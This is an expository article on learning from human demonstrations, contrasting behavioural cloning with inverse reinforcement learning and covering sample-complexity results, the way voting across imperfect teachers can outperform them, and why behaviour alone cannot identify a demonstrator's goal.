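# Human demonstrations as evidence of intent

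## Two ways to read a demonstration

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recorded examples of people doing it, called demonstrations. A demonstration can be a single action, a sequence of actions or a written answer, and it can also come from a stand-in for a person, such as an older control program. Engineers use demonstrations when a task is easier to do than to specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A good driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the kerb, choice of lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not believe they could write down how much weight each factor deserves.

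A system can copy what a person did in a demonstration, or it can treat those actions as evidence, possibly misleading, of what the person wanted and work towards that instead. The difference matters most when the demonstrator makes mistakes, because a faithful copy includes them.

### The action as a target

Both readings use terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to act to collect reward. At each moment, the person or machine is in a situation, called a state $s$, and takes an action $a$. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function, $R(s, a)$, scores actions or outcomes by how well they serve the goal. Researchers usually represent a person's intent, meaning what they wanted to achieve, as a reward function. This is a simplification, since people do not have a table of scores in their heads, but it lets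 an algorithm estimate intent.

The plainest way to copy is behavioural cloning: training a policy to predict the demonstrator's actions. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robotics textbook, present it as ordinary supervised learning. The engineer collects $N$ pairs of states and demonstrated actions, picks a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, picks a loss that measures the gap between predicted and demonstrated actions, and adjusts $\theta$ to shrink the loss. A common choice of loss is

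$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

which falls as the policy gives more probability to what the demonstrator did.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behavioural cloning for language models. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. Training raises the probability of every token in the demonstrated answer.

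The loss has no reward function. It measures only how well the model predicts the demonstrator's actions, so a slip of the hand counts as much as a deliberate choice.

### The action as evidence

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the same record but has a different goal, which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. An encyclopedia entry, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lists "intent recognition" as a synonym. Brown's lecture slides, *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, pair behavioural cloning with the question "How?" and IRL with "Why?".

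In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a robot has to cross a city quickly and an expert has supplied some routes. Under behavioural cloning, the robot might learn to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited. Under inverse reinforcement learning, it might learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and it can then look for such roads anywhere. A reward function can also carry over to a robot with a different body, for which the expert's movements might be a poor choice.

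Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and asked which reward functions would make it optimal.

Their answer for a world with finitely many states is short enough to derive. Give every state a reward and stack these numbers in a vector $R$. Call the observed action in each state $a_1$, let the matrix $P_{a_1}$ hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under that action, and let $\gamma$, a number below 1, discount later rewards. The long-run value of each state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the person goes next, $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, which gives $V = (I -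 \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$. The behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0,$$

where the sign means that no entry is negative. In words: from every state, the observed action leads on average to places at least as valuable as those any alternative leads to.

Many reward functions pass this test, including the useless one that is zero everywhere. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the field, explains how Ng and Russell chose among them. They preferred rewards under which the observed action is much better than the next best, and they penalised large rewards, which favours functions that reward only a few states.

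The weak point is the assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally. If the demonstrator takes one action that serves the goal badly, the true reward function fails the inequality and is ruled out. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work.

Abbeel and Ng loosened the assumption in 2004. Their expert is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise an unknown reward. They describe each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another, and they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of those features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the discounted total of each feature that the policy can expect to accumulate. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

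1. Find weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin.
2. Find the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.

The algorithm stops when the margin is small. At that point, some mixture of the collected policies has nearly the same feature totals as the expert, so it must score nearly as well as the expert under any weights of bounded size, including the unknown true weights.

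To test this, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately awful. The learned policy reproduced each style, at least qualitatively. The inferred weights mostly made sense too. For example, a collision carried a weight of −0.077 in the "nice" style and +0.234 in the "nasty" one, whose aim was to hit as many cars as possible. In a separate test on a 128-by-128 grid, the method approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than three simpler methods that copied actions. The grid expert acted optimally, so that comparison shows how much data each method needs but not how it handles an expert's mistakes.

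Abbeel and Ng guarantee that their 2004 algorithm finds a policy about as good as the expert's, but they say it need not recover the true reward function. This puts the algorithm somewhere between the two readings. It infers a reward along the way, but it still imitates the demonstrator, matching feature totals instead of single actions. If a driver habitually strays too close to the kerb, and distance from the kerb is one of the features, matching the totals reproduces the habit.

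### Bayes' rule and the behaviour model

The evidence reading becomes explicit in Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced in 2007. They combine prior knowledge with the evidence of the expert's actions, and the result is a probability distribution over reward functions where earlier methods gave a single answer. The tool is Bayes' rule:

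$$P(\text{intent} \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{intent}) \times P(\text{intent}).$$

The last factor, the prior, is how plausible each intent was before anyone saw the behaviour. The factor before it, the likelihood, is how probable the behaviour would be for a person with that intent. Multiplying the two for each intent and rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives the updated beliefs.

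The likelihood has to come from somewhere, and it comes from a behaviour model: an assumption about how likely each behaviour is for a person with a given intent. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, write it as a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call such a function a planner. Someone who is unsure which planner $p$ a person uses must average over the possibilities,

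$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p),$$

and without the probabilities $P(p)$ the sum has no value and Bayes' rule cannot start. (Armstrong and Mindermann go on to prove that watching behaviour cannot supply the missing assumption by itself.)

Two of the driving styles that Abbeel and Ng recorded make a convenient worked case. In one, a careful driver keeps to the right lane and leaves the road only to avoid cars. In the other, a hostile driver cruises off the road on the right and comes back on to hit cars. The careful driver was off the road on the right for 29.1% of the recording, the hostile one for 70.6%. Take these shares as the behaviour model, suppose that the two styles are equally likely beforehand, and look at one snapshot in which the car is off the road on the right. The probability that the driver is hostile becomes

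$$\frac{0.706 \times 0.5}{0.706 \times 0.5 + 0.291 \times 0.5} \approx 0.71.$$

A second such snapshot, from much later in the drive so that the two are roughly independent, raises it to about 0.85.

Suppose the snapshot shows a collision instead. The hostile driver was in collision for 6% of the recording and the careful driver never was. If the behaviour model keeps the careful driver's rate at zero, one collision makes it certain that the driver is hostile. But careful drivers do have accidents. If the model allows the careful driver to be in collision 1% of the time, the probability that the driver is hostile is $0.06 / (0.06 + 0.01)$, or about 0.86. The two calculations use the same evidence and prior, and differ only in how often they assume a careful driver collides. Under the second assumption, a few more minutes of clean driving could overturn the conclusion.

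### Why actions and intent come apart

A person's action can differ from what their intent alone would predict because they made a random error, made a systematic error, or picked one of several equally good options.

Random error, such as a slip of the hand or a brief lapse of attention, varies from one occasion or person to another. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled how people drive and navigate in the real world, and described such data as "inherently noisy and imperfect". Systematic error recurs in the same direction. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that human departures from rationality are often systematic: people are loss-averse and inconsistent over time, forget things, plan only a few steps ahead, and act on false beliefs.

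The statistical difference is easy to see with a single number. Suppose a driver means to stay $\theta$ centimetres from the kerb, and observation $i$ of the distance is

$$x_i = \theta + b + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is a random wobble that averages zero and $b$ is a constant bias. The mean of $n$ independent observations settles on $\theta + b$, with a typical error around that value of $\sigma / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the wobble. Say the driver aims for 100 cm and wobbles by 20 cm. A hundred observations pin the mean down to within about 2 cm, and ten thousand to within 0.2 cm. If the driver also misjudges the width of the car and always sits 15 cm too far out, the mean settles on 115 cm. More data does nothing about the 15 cm. It only makes the wrong figure look more precise.

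Whether an error cancels out depends on whose demonstrations are pooled. One driver's misjudgement is systematic for that driver, but it behaves like noise across many drivers who misjudge in different directions. If every car of one model has a badly placed mirror, the mirror biases all their drivers in the same direction, and pooling those drivers' demonstrations doesn't remove the error.

A demonstrator's choice can be arbitrary without being a mistake. Gammelli and colleagues note that a task can have more than one optimal policy. For example, a driver with two equally fast roads home may take the left one every day without preferring it. A system that copies this habit loses nothing as long as both roads stay open, but a system that treats it as evidence of intent may wrongly conclude that the driver cares about going left.

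Some behaviour falls outside this scheme because the person is not trying to carry out the task. Schwarzer and colleagues give the example of gestures, which people use to communicate a goal instead of achieving it.

### Ten train tickets

A small example, which can be worked by hand, combines these difficulties. A clerk books ten train tickets, choosing each time between a direct train, a cheaper journey with one change, and a late-night bargain. The clerk has the same goal throughout, either to save time or to save money, and an observer assigns each goal a probability of 1/2 before seeing the bookings. The table shows the clerk's bookings and the value of each ticket type under each goal.

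| Ticket | Times booked | Worth if the goal is saving time | Worth if the goal is saving money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Cheaper, one change | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Late-night bargain | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Under either goal, some of the ten bookings were not the best choice, so the clerk must have made mistakes. Arbitrary choice between equally good options can't explain the mixture of ticket types, because no two types are equally good under either goal. It can only explain smaller choices, such as why the clerk booked the 9:05 direct train rather than the equally fast 9:35. If the clerk occasionally clicked on the wrong line, that would be random error.

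The booking site also lists direct trains first. A clerk in a hurry may take whatever is at the top, and that habit makes direct tickets more likely on every booking, no matter how many there are. Six direct tickets could come from a clerk who wants to save time, or from one who wants to save money but seldom scrolls down.

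## When copying the demonstrator is enough

Copying a demonstrator doesn't require a theory of how people make mistakes. If the demonstrator does the task well, a close copy will too, and the main remaining question is how many demonstrations it takes to produce one.

### How many demonstrations a copy needs

Minimising the behavioural cloning loss, or log-loss, over a class of policies $\Pi$ is maximum likelihood estimation. Given $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each, it selects a policy $\hat\pi$.

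Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved how well this policy performs if the demonstrator's own policy, $\pi^*$, is somewhere in $\Pi$. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average total reward that a policy earns in one run of the task, and let that total lie between 0 and $R$. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

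$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the copy falls short of the demonstrator by at most 8.5% of the reward range. Ten times as many demonstrations would shrink this bound tenfold. Increasing the number of candidate policies from a thousand to a million would raise the bound from 8.5% to only about 14%, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of policies.

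The bound does not depend on the length of the task, $H$. Earlier analyses had an extra factor of $H$ because a cloned driver who drifts slightly off course reaches positions that no demonstration covers, and does worse there. Foster and colleagues avoid this factor by analyzing whole runs instead of single steps. The log-loss of a demonstration, summed over its steps, is the negative log of the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrator's choices over the entire run. Training therefore fits the distribution over whole runs to within a squared Hellinger distance (a standard measure of the gap between two distributions) of $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. The probability that the copy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run is at most four times that distance, and a departure lowers the run's total reward by at most $R$. The factors of 4 and 2 multiply to give the 8 in the bound.

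The horizon can still matter through $\Pi$. If a policy has a separate rule for every step, the size of the class grows with $H$, and so does its logarithm. Language models avoid this by using the same parameters at every step. In experiments, Foster and colleagues cloned trained networks on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and longer runs did not widen the gap between copy and expert. Longer sequences did widen it on a task of closing nested brackets in the right order, which they attributed to long sequences requiring a more complex expert. Each copy had the same architecture as its expert, so the assumption that $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator held by construction.

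A demonstrator who varies their actions is harder to copy. In general, the gap between the copy's performance and the demonstrator's then shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so halving the gap takes four times the data.

This theory does not require a good demonstrator. The bound compares the copy with whatever the demonstrator does, so with more data the copy reproduces any bad habits more faithfully.

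The theory does require the demonstrator to be in the class. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied misspecification, where the demonstrator is outside the class. If the best policy in the class misses the demonstrator by a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon^2$, log-loss training can return a policy that misses by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2 H$, so errors compound again. They also prove that no training objective that sums a loss over tokens can avoid this growth. A different estimator avoids it in principle, but is impractical to compute.

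### Assuming a simple goal instead of a simple person

Nobody has a short list of policies that is sure to contain a given human being. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, propose putting the assumption somewhere else. They treat a question as the situation and a complete answer as a single action, which fits supervised fine-tuning, and they distinguish two things a learner might know in advance:

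- Under the demonstrator-class assumption, the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class $\Pi$, and the reward can be anything.
- Under the reward-class assumption, the true reward function belongs to a known class $\mathcal{R}$, and the demonstrator can be anyone.

For maths homework, a demonstrator class has to describe how particular students write out their solutions, down to the wording, while a reward class only has to describe what makes a solution correct.

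When every demonstrated answer is correct, assuming a small reward class is weaker than assuming a small policy class. If a small class of policies contains the demonstrator's, each policy in it can be turned into a reward function that assigns 1 to any answer the policy might give and 0 to every other answer. This produces at most as many reward functions as there were policies. The reward function built from the demonstrator's policy assigns 1 only to correct answers, because the demonstrator gives only correct answers. A learner that can handle small reward classes can therefore handle small policy classes.

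A single reward function can have many optimal policies. Suppose there are ten questions with three correct answers each, and consider only demonstrators who choose evenly among one, two or all three of the correct answers to each question. There are seven ways to do this for each question, so there are $7^{10}$ policies, about 282 million, and all of them are optimal.

Maximum likelihood can fail when the reward class is small but the policy class is large. The counterexample from Joshi and colleagues has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate reward functions. Under $r_0$, only 0 is ever correct. Under $r_{01}$, both answers are always correct. The true reward function is $r_0$, and the demonstrator always answers 0. Suppose the learner maximises likelihood over all policies that give only correct answers under at least one of the two reward functions. The policy it chooses must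 answer 0 on every training question, but it can answer 1 on all other questions, because those answers are correct under $r_{01}$. If there are so many possible questions that the training set covers almost none of them, a policy that does this is almost always wrong, however many demonstrations it was trained on.

The failure depends on an unlucky tie, since a policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood. Allowing only one policy per reward function, the one that picks evenly among all its correct answers, breaks the tie but can make things worse. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers. The true reward accepts answers 1 to 11, a rival reward accepts answer 1 and answers 12 to 20, and the demonstrator always gives answer 1. The policy for the true reward gives answer 1 with probability 1/11, and the policy for the rival gives it with probability 1/10. Maximum likelihood therefore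 picks the rival's policy, which is right one time in ten. Joshi and colleagues prove that the success rate can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Their own learner hedges across the candidate rewards. When the demonstrator is always correct, it works like this:

1. Give every candidate reward function a weight of 1.
2. When a question arrives, add up, for each possible answer, the weights of the reward functions that accept it. Give the answer with the largest total.
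3. Look at the demonstrated answer, and set to zero the weight of every reward function that rejects it.
4. Among the rest, double the weight of every reward function that rejects the answer the learner gave. Then return to step 2.

The doubling works, even though the learner never finds out whether its own answer was right, because the total weight starts at $|\mathcal{R}|$ and never rises. The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one. So the weight that step 3 removes, from reward functions that accept the learner's answer and reject the demonstrated one, is at least as large as the weight that step 4 adds. Each real mistake doubles the weight of the true reward function, so after $M$ mistakes $2^M \le |\mathcal{R}|$, which gives $M \le \log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$.

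With 1,024 candidate reward functions, the learner makes at most ten mistakes. Without the doubling, it would be a majority vote among the reward functions not yet ruled out. On some classes of the same size, that vote makes at least 511 mistakes. In the two-answer counterexample, the learner starts with a weight of 2 on answer 0 and 1 on answer 1, and is never wrong.

To turn this into a policy for new questions, the learner runs through its $m$ demonstrations once and keeps the rule it was using at each step. It then answers each new question with one of those rules, picked at random. If the demonstrations are all optimal, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

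$$\frac{16 \log|\mathcal{R}| + 12 \log(2/\delta)}{m}.$$

Neither the number of possible answers nor the number of correct ones matters. The learner also does not need to imitate the demonstrator's style. For example, if every answer to every question were correct, any policy would always answer correctly without demonstrations, even though no amount of data would reveal which answers a particular demonstrator prefers on new questions.

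A direct implementation is computationally demanding because it stores a weight for every reward function, and the number of reward functions grows exponentially with the number of parameters that describe them. Joshi and colleagues leave a version for fine-tuning language models as an open problem, though other methods derive rewards from SFT data.

The case for copying also depends heavily on the reward class being finite. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that with infinite classes, correct demonstrations can be a poor source of information. In one of its examples, each question has three possible answers. Either answer 1 is correct for every question, along with one of answers 2 and 3 depending on the question, or answers 2 and 3 are both correct for every question and answer 1 never is. A learner that could propose answer 1 once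 and be told whether it was right would know what to do from then on. But if the demonstrator makes no mistakes and happens never to give answer 1, the learner cannot work out which case holds, however many demonstrations it sees.

Even when learning is possible, it can require many demonstrations. Hanneke and colleagues show that if each question has at most $\ell$ correct answers, the number of demonstrations needed to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$ can grow like $1/\varepsilon^\ell$. Seeing the full set of correct answers for each training question would reduce this to roughly $1/\varepsilon$. With three correct answers per question, cutting the error tenfold could take about a thousand times as many demonstrations, compared with about ten times as many full sets.

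### What happens when the demonstrator is wrong

Joshi and colleagues also allow for a demonstrator who makes mistakes. The learner can no longer discard a reward function because one demonstrated answer scores badly under it, so it trims the weight instead. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the demonstrator's average reward falls short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and the dependence on $\delta$, the learner trails the demonstrator by at most

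$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta \log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}} + \frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}.$$

A perfect demonstrator has $\Delta = 0$, which leaves only the fast second term. For anyone else, the slower first term eventually dominates.

Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that the slow term is unavoidable for a learner that gives one answer. Their example has one question and two answers, $a$ and $b$, only one of which is right. The demonstrator gives the right one slightly more than half the time, say 52%. To match that, the learner has to work out which answer is more common, and telling 52% from 48% takes a large sample. In general, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations. If the learner may return both answers and get credit for the better one, the requirement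 drops to the order of $1/\varepsilon$.

In all these results, the benchmark is the demonstrator's own average reward. If the demonstrator in the example were right only 40% of the time, because $b$ is a tempting mistake, a learner that was also right 40% of the time would meet the guarantee without finding out that the demonstrator was aiming for $a$. Joshi and colleagues say explicitly that the weighted rewards inside their learner are not estimates of the true reward. These rewards serve to expose differences between the learner and the demonstrator.

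### How a copier can beat its teachers

Matching the demonstrator is the minimum, and copies sometimes perform much better. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in written records of human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the moves and results but not the players' ratings or pictures of the board. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its lower levels.

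The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only when the researchers set the temperature close to zero. Temperature controls how a model picks a move from its predictions. At temperature 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts a human would. Lower temperatures make it favour the most likely moves more strongly, and near zero it almost always plays the most likely one.

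Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the simplest setting, a copy at temperature 1 cannot beat the best teacher. In that setting every teacher contributes equally to every position, so a perfect copy plays the average of their policies and earns the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the reward of the best. At low temperature, the copy in effect plays the move that would win a vote among the teachers.

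A low-temperature copy of many players plays their most common move, so it can play far better than any of them when their errors are random, but it amplifies errors they share. Suppose each player finds the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among six bad moves. The best move gets 40% of the choices and each bad move gets 10%, so the copy plays the best move every time. If the other 60% of choices all go to the same bad move instead, the copy plays that move every time and does worse than the players it learned from.

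In the chess data, the vote helped mostly in a minority of positions. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.001 for the model capped at 1000, the average estimated chance of winning rose only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions it rose by more than five percentage points. The model chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits the common view that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that they make different blunders.

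The model capped at 1500 did not beat its cap. Zhang and colleagues think the players it learned from were too alike. In positions that came up often, they found that players' moves varied less at each higher cap. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three datasets and on common positions, which leave out most of the middle of the game. The researchers also stress that voting only removes errors and gives no evidence that a model can find ideas no human teacher would have had.

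In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a later test in which they controlled the errors directly. They invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who each held some true beliefs and some false ones about it, and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text that the experts "wrote". With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1 it stayed close to the level of a single expert. The model could outperform every expert at temperature zero because the experts' true beliefs agreed while their false beliefs differed.

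Abreu and colleagues accept that real errors are rarely independent, since people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions. They argue that a model that copies people can still outperform them if they write more about what they know, because most answers to each question then come from those who know the answer. In their simulations, even experts who each knew 1% of the facts could produce a nearly perfect model, provided that there were enough of them and they mostly kept to their own subjects. This condition is demanding, because it protects against a misconception only if the people who hold it write fairly little about the subject.

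Another experiment used questions that no single expert could answer, because each required two linked facts and different experts knew each one. A larger model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. So copying can sometimes combine experts' knowledge as well as filter out their errors, much as strong models can outperform the weaker models that supervise them.

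Engineers who pool demonstrations from several people run into the same limits. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that much earlier work assumed a single, near-optimal expert, and that even methods designed for noisy data tend to assume that expert behaviour dominates the data, which fails if most people share a flaw. Sometimes the demonstrators want different things, and a vote then settles a disagreement about goals rather than facts. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) handles experts who trade off several objectives differently by training a separate imitator for each expert. Each imitator also learns from the other experts' data, but only in situations where no two experts have chosen different actions.

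### Copying the clerk

The clerk with ten train tickets shows what is at stake in choosing between a faithful copy and a vote. A faithful copy books direct trains, cheaper journeys and late-night bargains in the clerk's own 60/30/10 mix. If the clerk wants to save time, so that the three are worth 2, 1 and 0, the copy earns

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.5$$

per ticket on average. If the clerk wants to save money, it earns $0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$. Both figures equal the clerk's own average.

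Lowering the temperature makes the copy favor the most common choice more strongly. In most language models, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which turns 60/30/10 into about 78/20/2. At a temperature close to zero, the copy books a direct train every time.

| Booking rule | Average worth if the goal is saving time | Average worth if the goal is saving money |
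|---|---|---|
| Copy the 60/30/10 mix | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Copy at temperature 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.24 |
| Always book the commonest ticket | 2 | 0 |

If the clerk was trying to save time and sometimes made mistakes, the vote removes those mistakes and the copy performs better than the clerk. But if the clerk was trying to save money and kept booking the direct trains at the top of the page, the vote removes the only four bookings that served that goal.

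Hedging across both goals doesn't help here. With enough bookings, the learner from Joshi and colleagues would do about as well as the clerk whichever goal is the true one. But every ticket's two values add up to 2, so anything gained under one goal is lost under the other. The learner can match the clerk under both goals only by earning exactly 1.5 and 0.5, as the plain copy does. Chakraborty and Ma would let the learner offer two tickets at once. Offering a direct train and a late-night bargain would guarantee that one of them is worth 2, but somebody who knows the goal would have to choose between them.

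## Why behaviour alone cannot settle the goal

Suppose the observer saw the train clerk make a million bookings instead of ten. The observer could then be almost certain of the clerk's policy from the shares of direct, cheaper and late-night tickets, but still couldn't tell whether the clerk wants direct trains or just rarely scrolls down.

Theorists study the limits of behavioural data by assuming that the observer knows the demonstrator's exact policy. Even then, several reward functions always fit. Some differ only in scale, offset or an adjustment called shaping. Others differ only in situations that nobody has observed. Observing the demonstrator in varied environments can remove most of these ambiguities. But different reward functions can also fit the same behaviour when the observer pairs them with different assumptions about how the demonstrator pursues goals, and further observation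 cannot remove that ambiguity.

### Scale, offset and shaping

If a clerk values the three tickets at 2, 1 and 0, doubling every value or adding 5 to each does not change the ranking. Someone who knew exactly how error-prone the clerk is could work out the scale, but the scale does not affect which ticket to book.

In tasks with several steps, shaping gives each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, a roundabout has a potential of 10, and everywhere else has a potential of zero. A driver gains an extra $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ on entering the roundabout and loses 10 on leaving it one step later. Discounted to the moment of entry, the loss is also $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the two cancel and no route becomes better or worse.

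Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom this leaves. They assume that the demonstrator favours better actions according to a known formula, in which $\lambda$ sets how random the choices are. Every reward function that fits the policy $\pi$ then has the form

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

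where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $v$ can be any function of the state. The terms in $v$ are shaping. In a world with 100 states and four actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and the 100 values of $v$ remain free. Economists who infer preferences from choices face the same limit, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the basic result to Magnac and Thesmar's econometric work of 2002.

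This freedom is harmless if the system acts in the same environment as the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by shaping, by a positive scale factor, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Under the standard models of a noisy demonstrator, the reward functions that fit the behaviour differ at most in these ways.

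A demonstrator who never errs reveals less about their goal than one who sometimes does. If a clerk choosing among three tickets always books the direct train, the observer learns that it ranks first but not how the other two rank, so the values 2, 1, 0 and 2, 0, 1 fit the bookings equally well. If the clerk sometimes books the second-best ticket, and less often the worst, the observer can infer the whole ranking, provided the observer is right about how the clerk makes mistakes.

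### Situations nobody has observed

If the booking site has never listed coaches, the clerk's record would look the same whether the clerk loves coaches or hates them. Another thousand train bookings would not help us tell which is true, but adding coaches to the site would.

Sometimes the gap in the record is harder to spot. Suppose a train runs late one day in ten. One clerk values it at 2 whether or not it is late. Another values it at 20 when it is late, perhaps for the compensation, and at 0 when it is on time, which also averages 2. Both clerks book the train equally often. If the delays then stop, the train is still worth 2 to the first clerk but nothing to the second.

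Skalse and Abate show that such cases rule out any general guarantee that a reward learned in one environment will work in another. However small the change in the probabilities, some reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well will rank policies in almost opposite orders in the new environment. The same happens if the system discounts the future at a different rate from the demonstrator. Small changes can have this effect because the theorem allows rewards of any size. With a large enough bonus for lateness and a matching penalty for punctuality, a rise in delays from 10% to 11% can reverse a ranking. Small changes pose less of a risk if the observer can rule out implausibly large rewards.

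More varied evidence narrows the possibilities. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover a reward that depends only on state and action, up to a constant, from demonstrators who share it but discount the future at two different rates, or who act in sufficiently different environments. In the roundabout example, the reward of 10 on leaving is worth only 5 on entry to an impatient driver with $\gamma = 0.5$, so the roundabout yields a net gain of 4 and is worth a detour. If an impatient driver with the same goal does not make that detour, the observer can discard that reward function. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition on the environments and discount rates that holds exactly when they are varied enough.

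When nobody can run the experiment, researchers can rely on an assumption instead. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and seldom changed the rate. Gillingham and colleagues used data on how Danish car owners buy and trade cars under the high tax to infer what the owners want, then predicted what they would do under a lower tax. The prediction depends on the assumption that the owners choose rationally. Cao and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat the formula that links rewards to choices as known.

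### Goals and ways of pursuing them

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens when the observer has no such formula. Take a clerk who books a direct train every time. At least four explanations fit:

| What the clerk wants | How the clerk chooses |
|---|---|
| To save time | Books the best ticket for the goal |
| To save money | Books whatever is at the top of the page |
| To save money | Books the worst ticket for the goal |
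| Nothing in particular | Books direct trains out of habit |

Moving direct trains to the bottom of the page would test the second explanation. But whatever the clerk does next, someone can describe a slightly more elaborate habit that fits the new result and leaves the goal undetermined. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this is always possible.

1. The observer knows the environment and knows what the person would do in every situation. Further watching can therefore add nothing.
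2. The person has a reward function $R$, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner $p$, which turns reward functions into policies. A planner-reward pair is compatible with the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.
3. For every reward function there is a compatible planner. The proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the reward function and always return $\pi$.

So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's principle that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is" without a further premise.

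They also ask how badly a system could do if it acted on a guess. A policy's regret is the gap between the reward it earns and the most that any policy could earn. Using a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever policy the system follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

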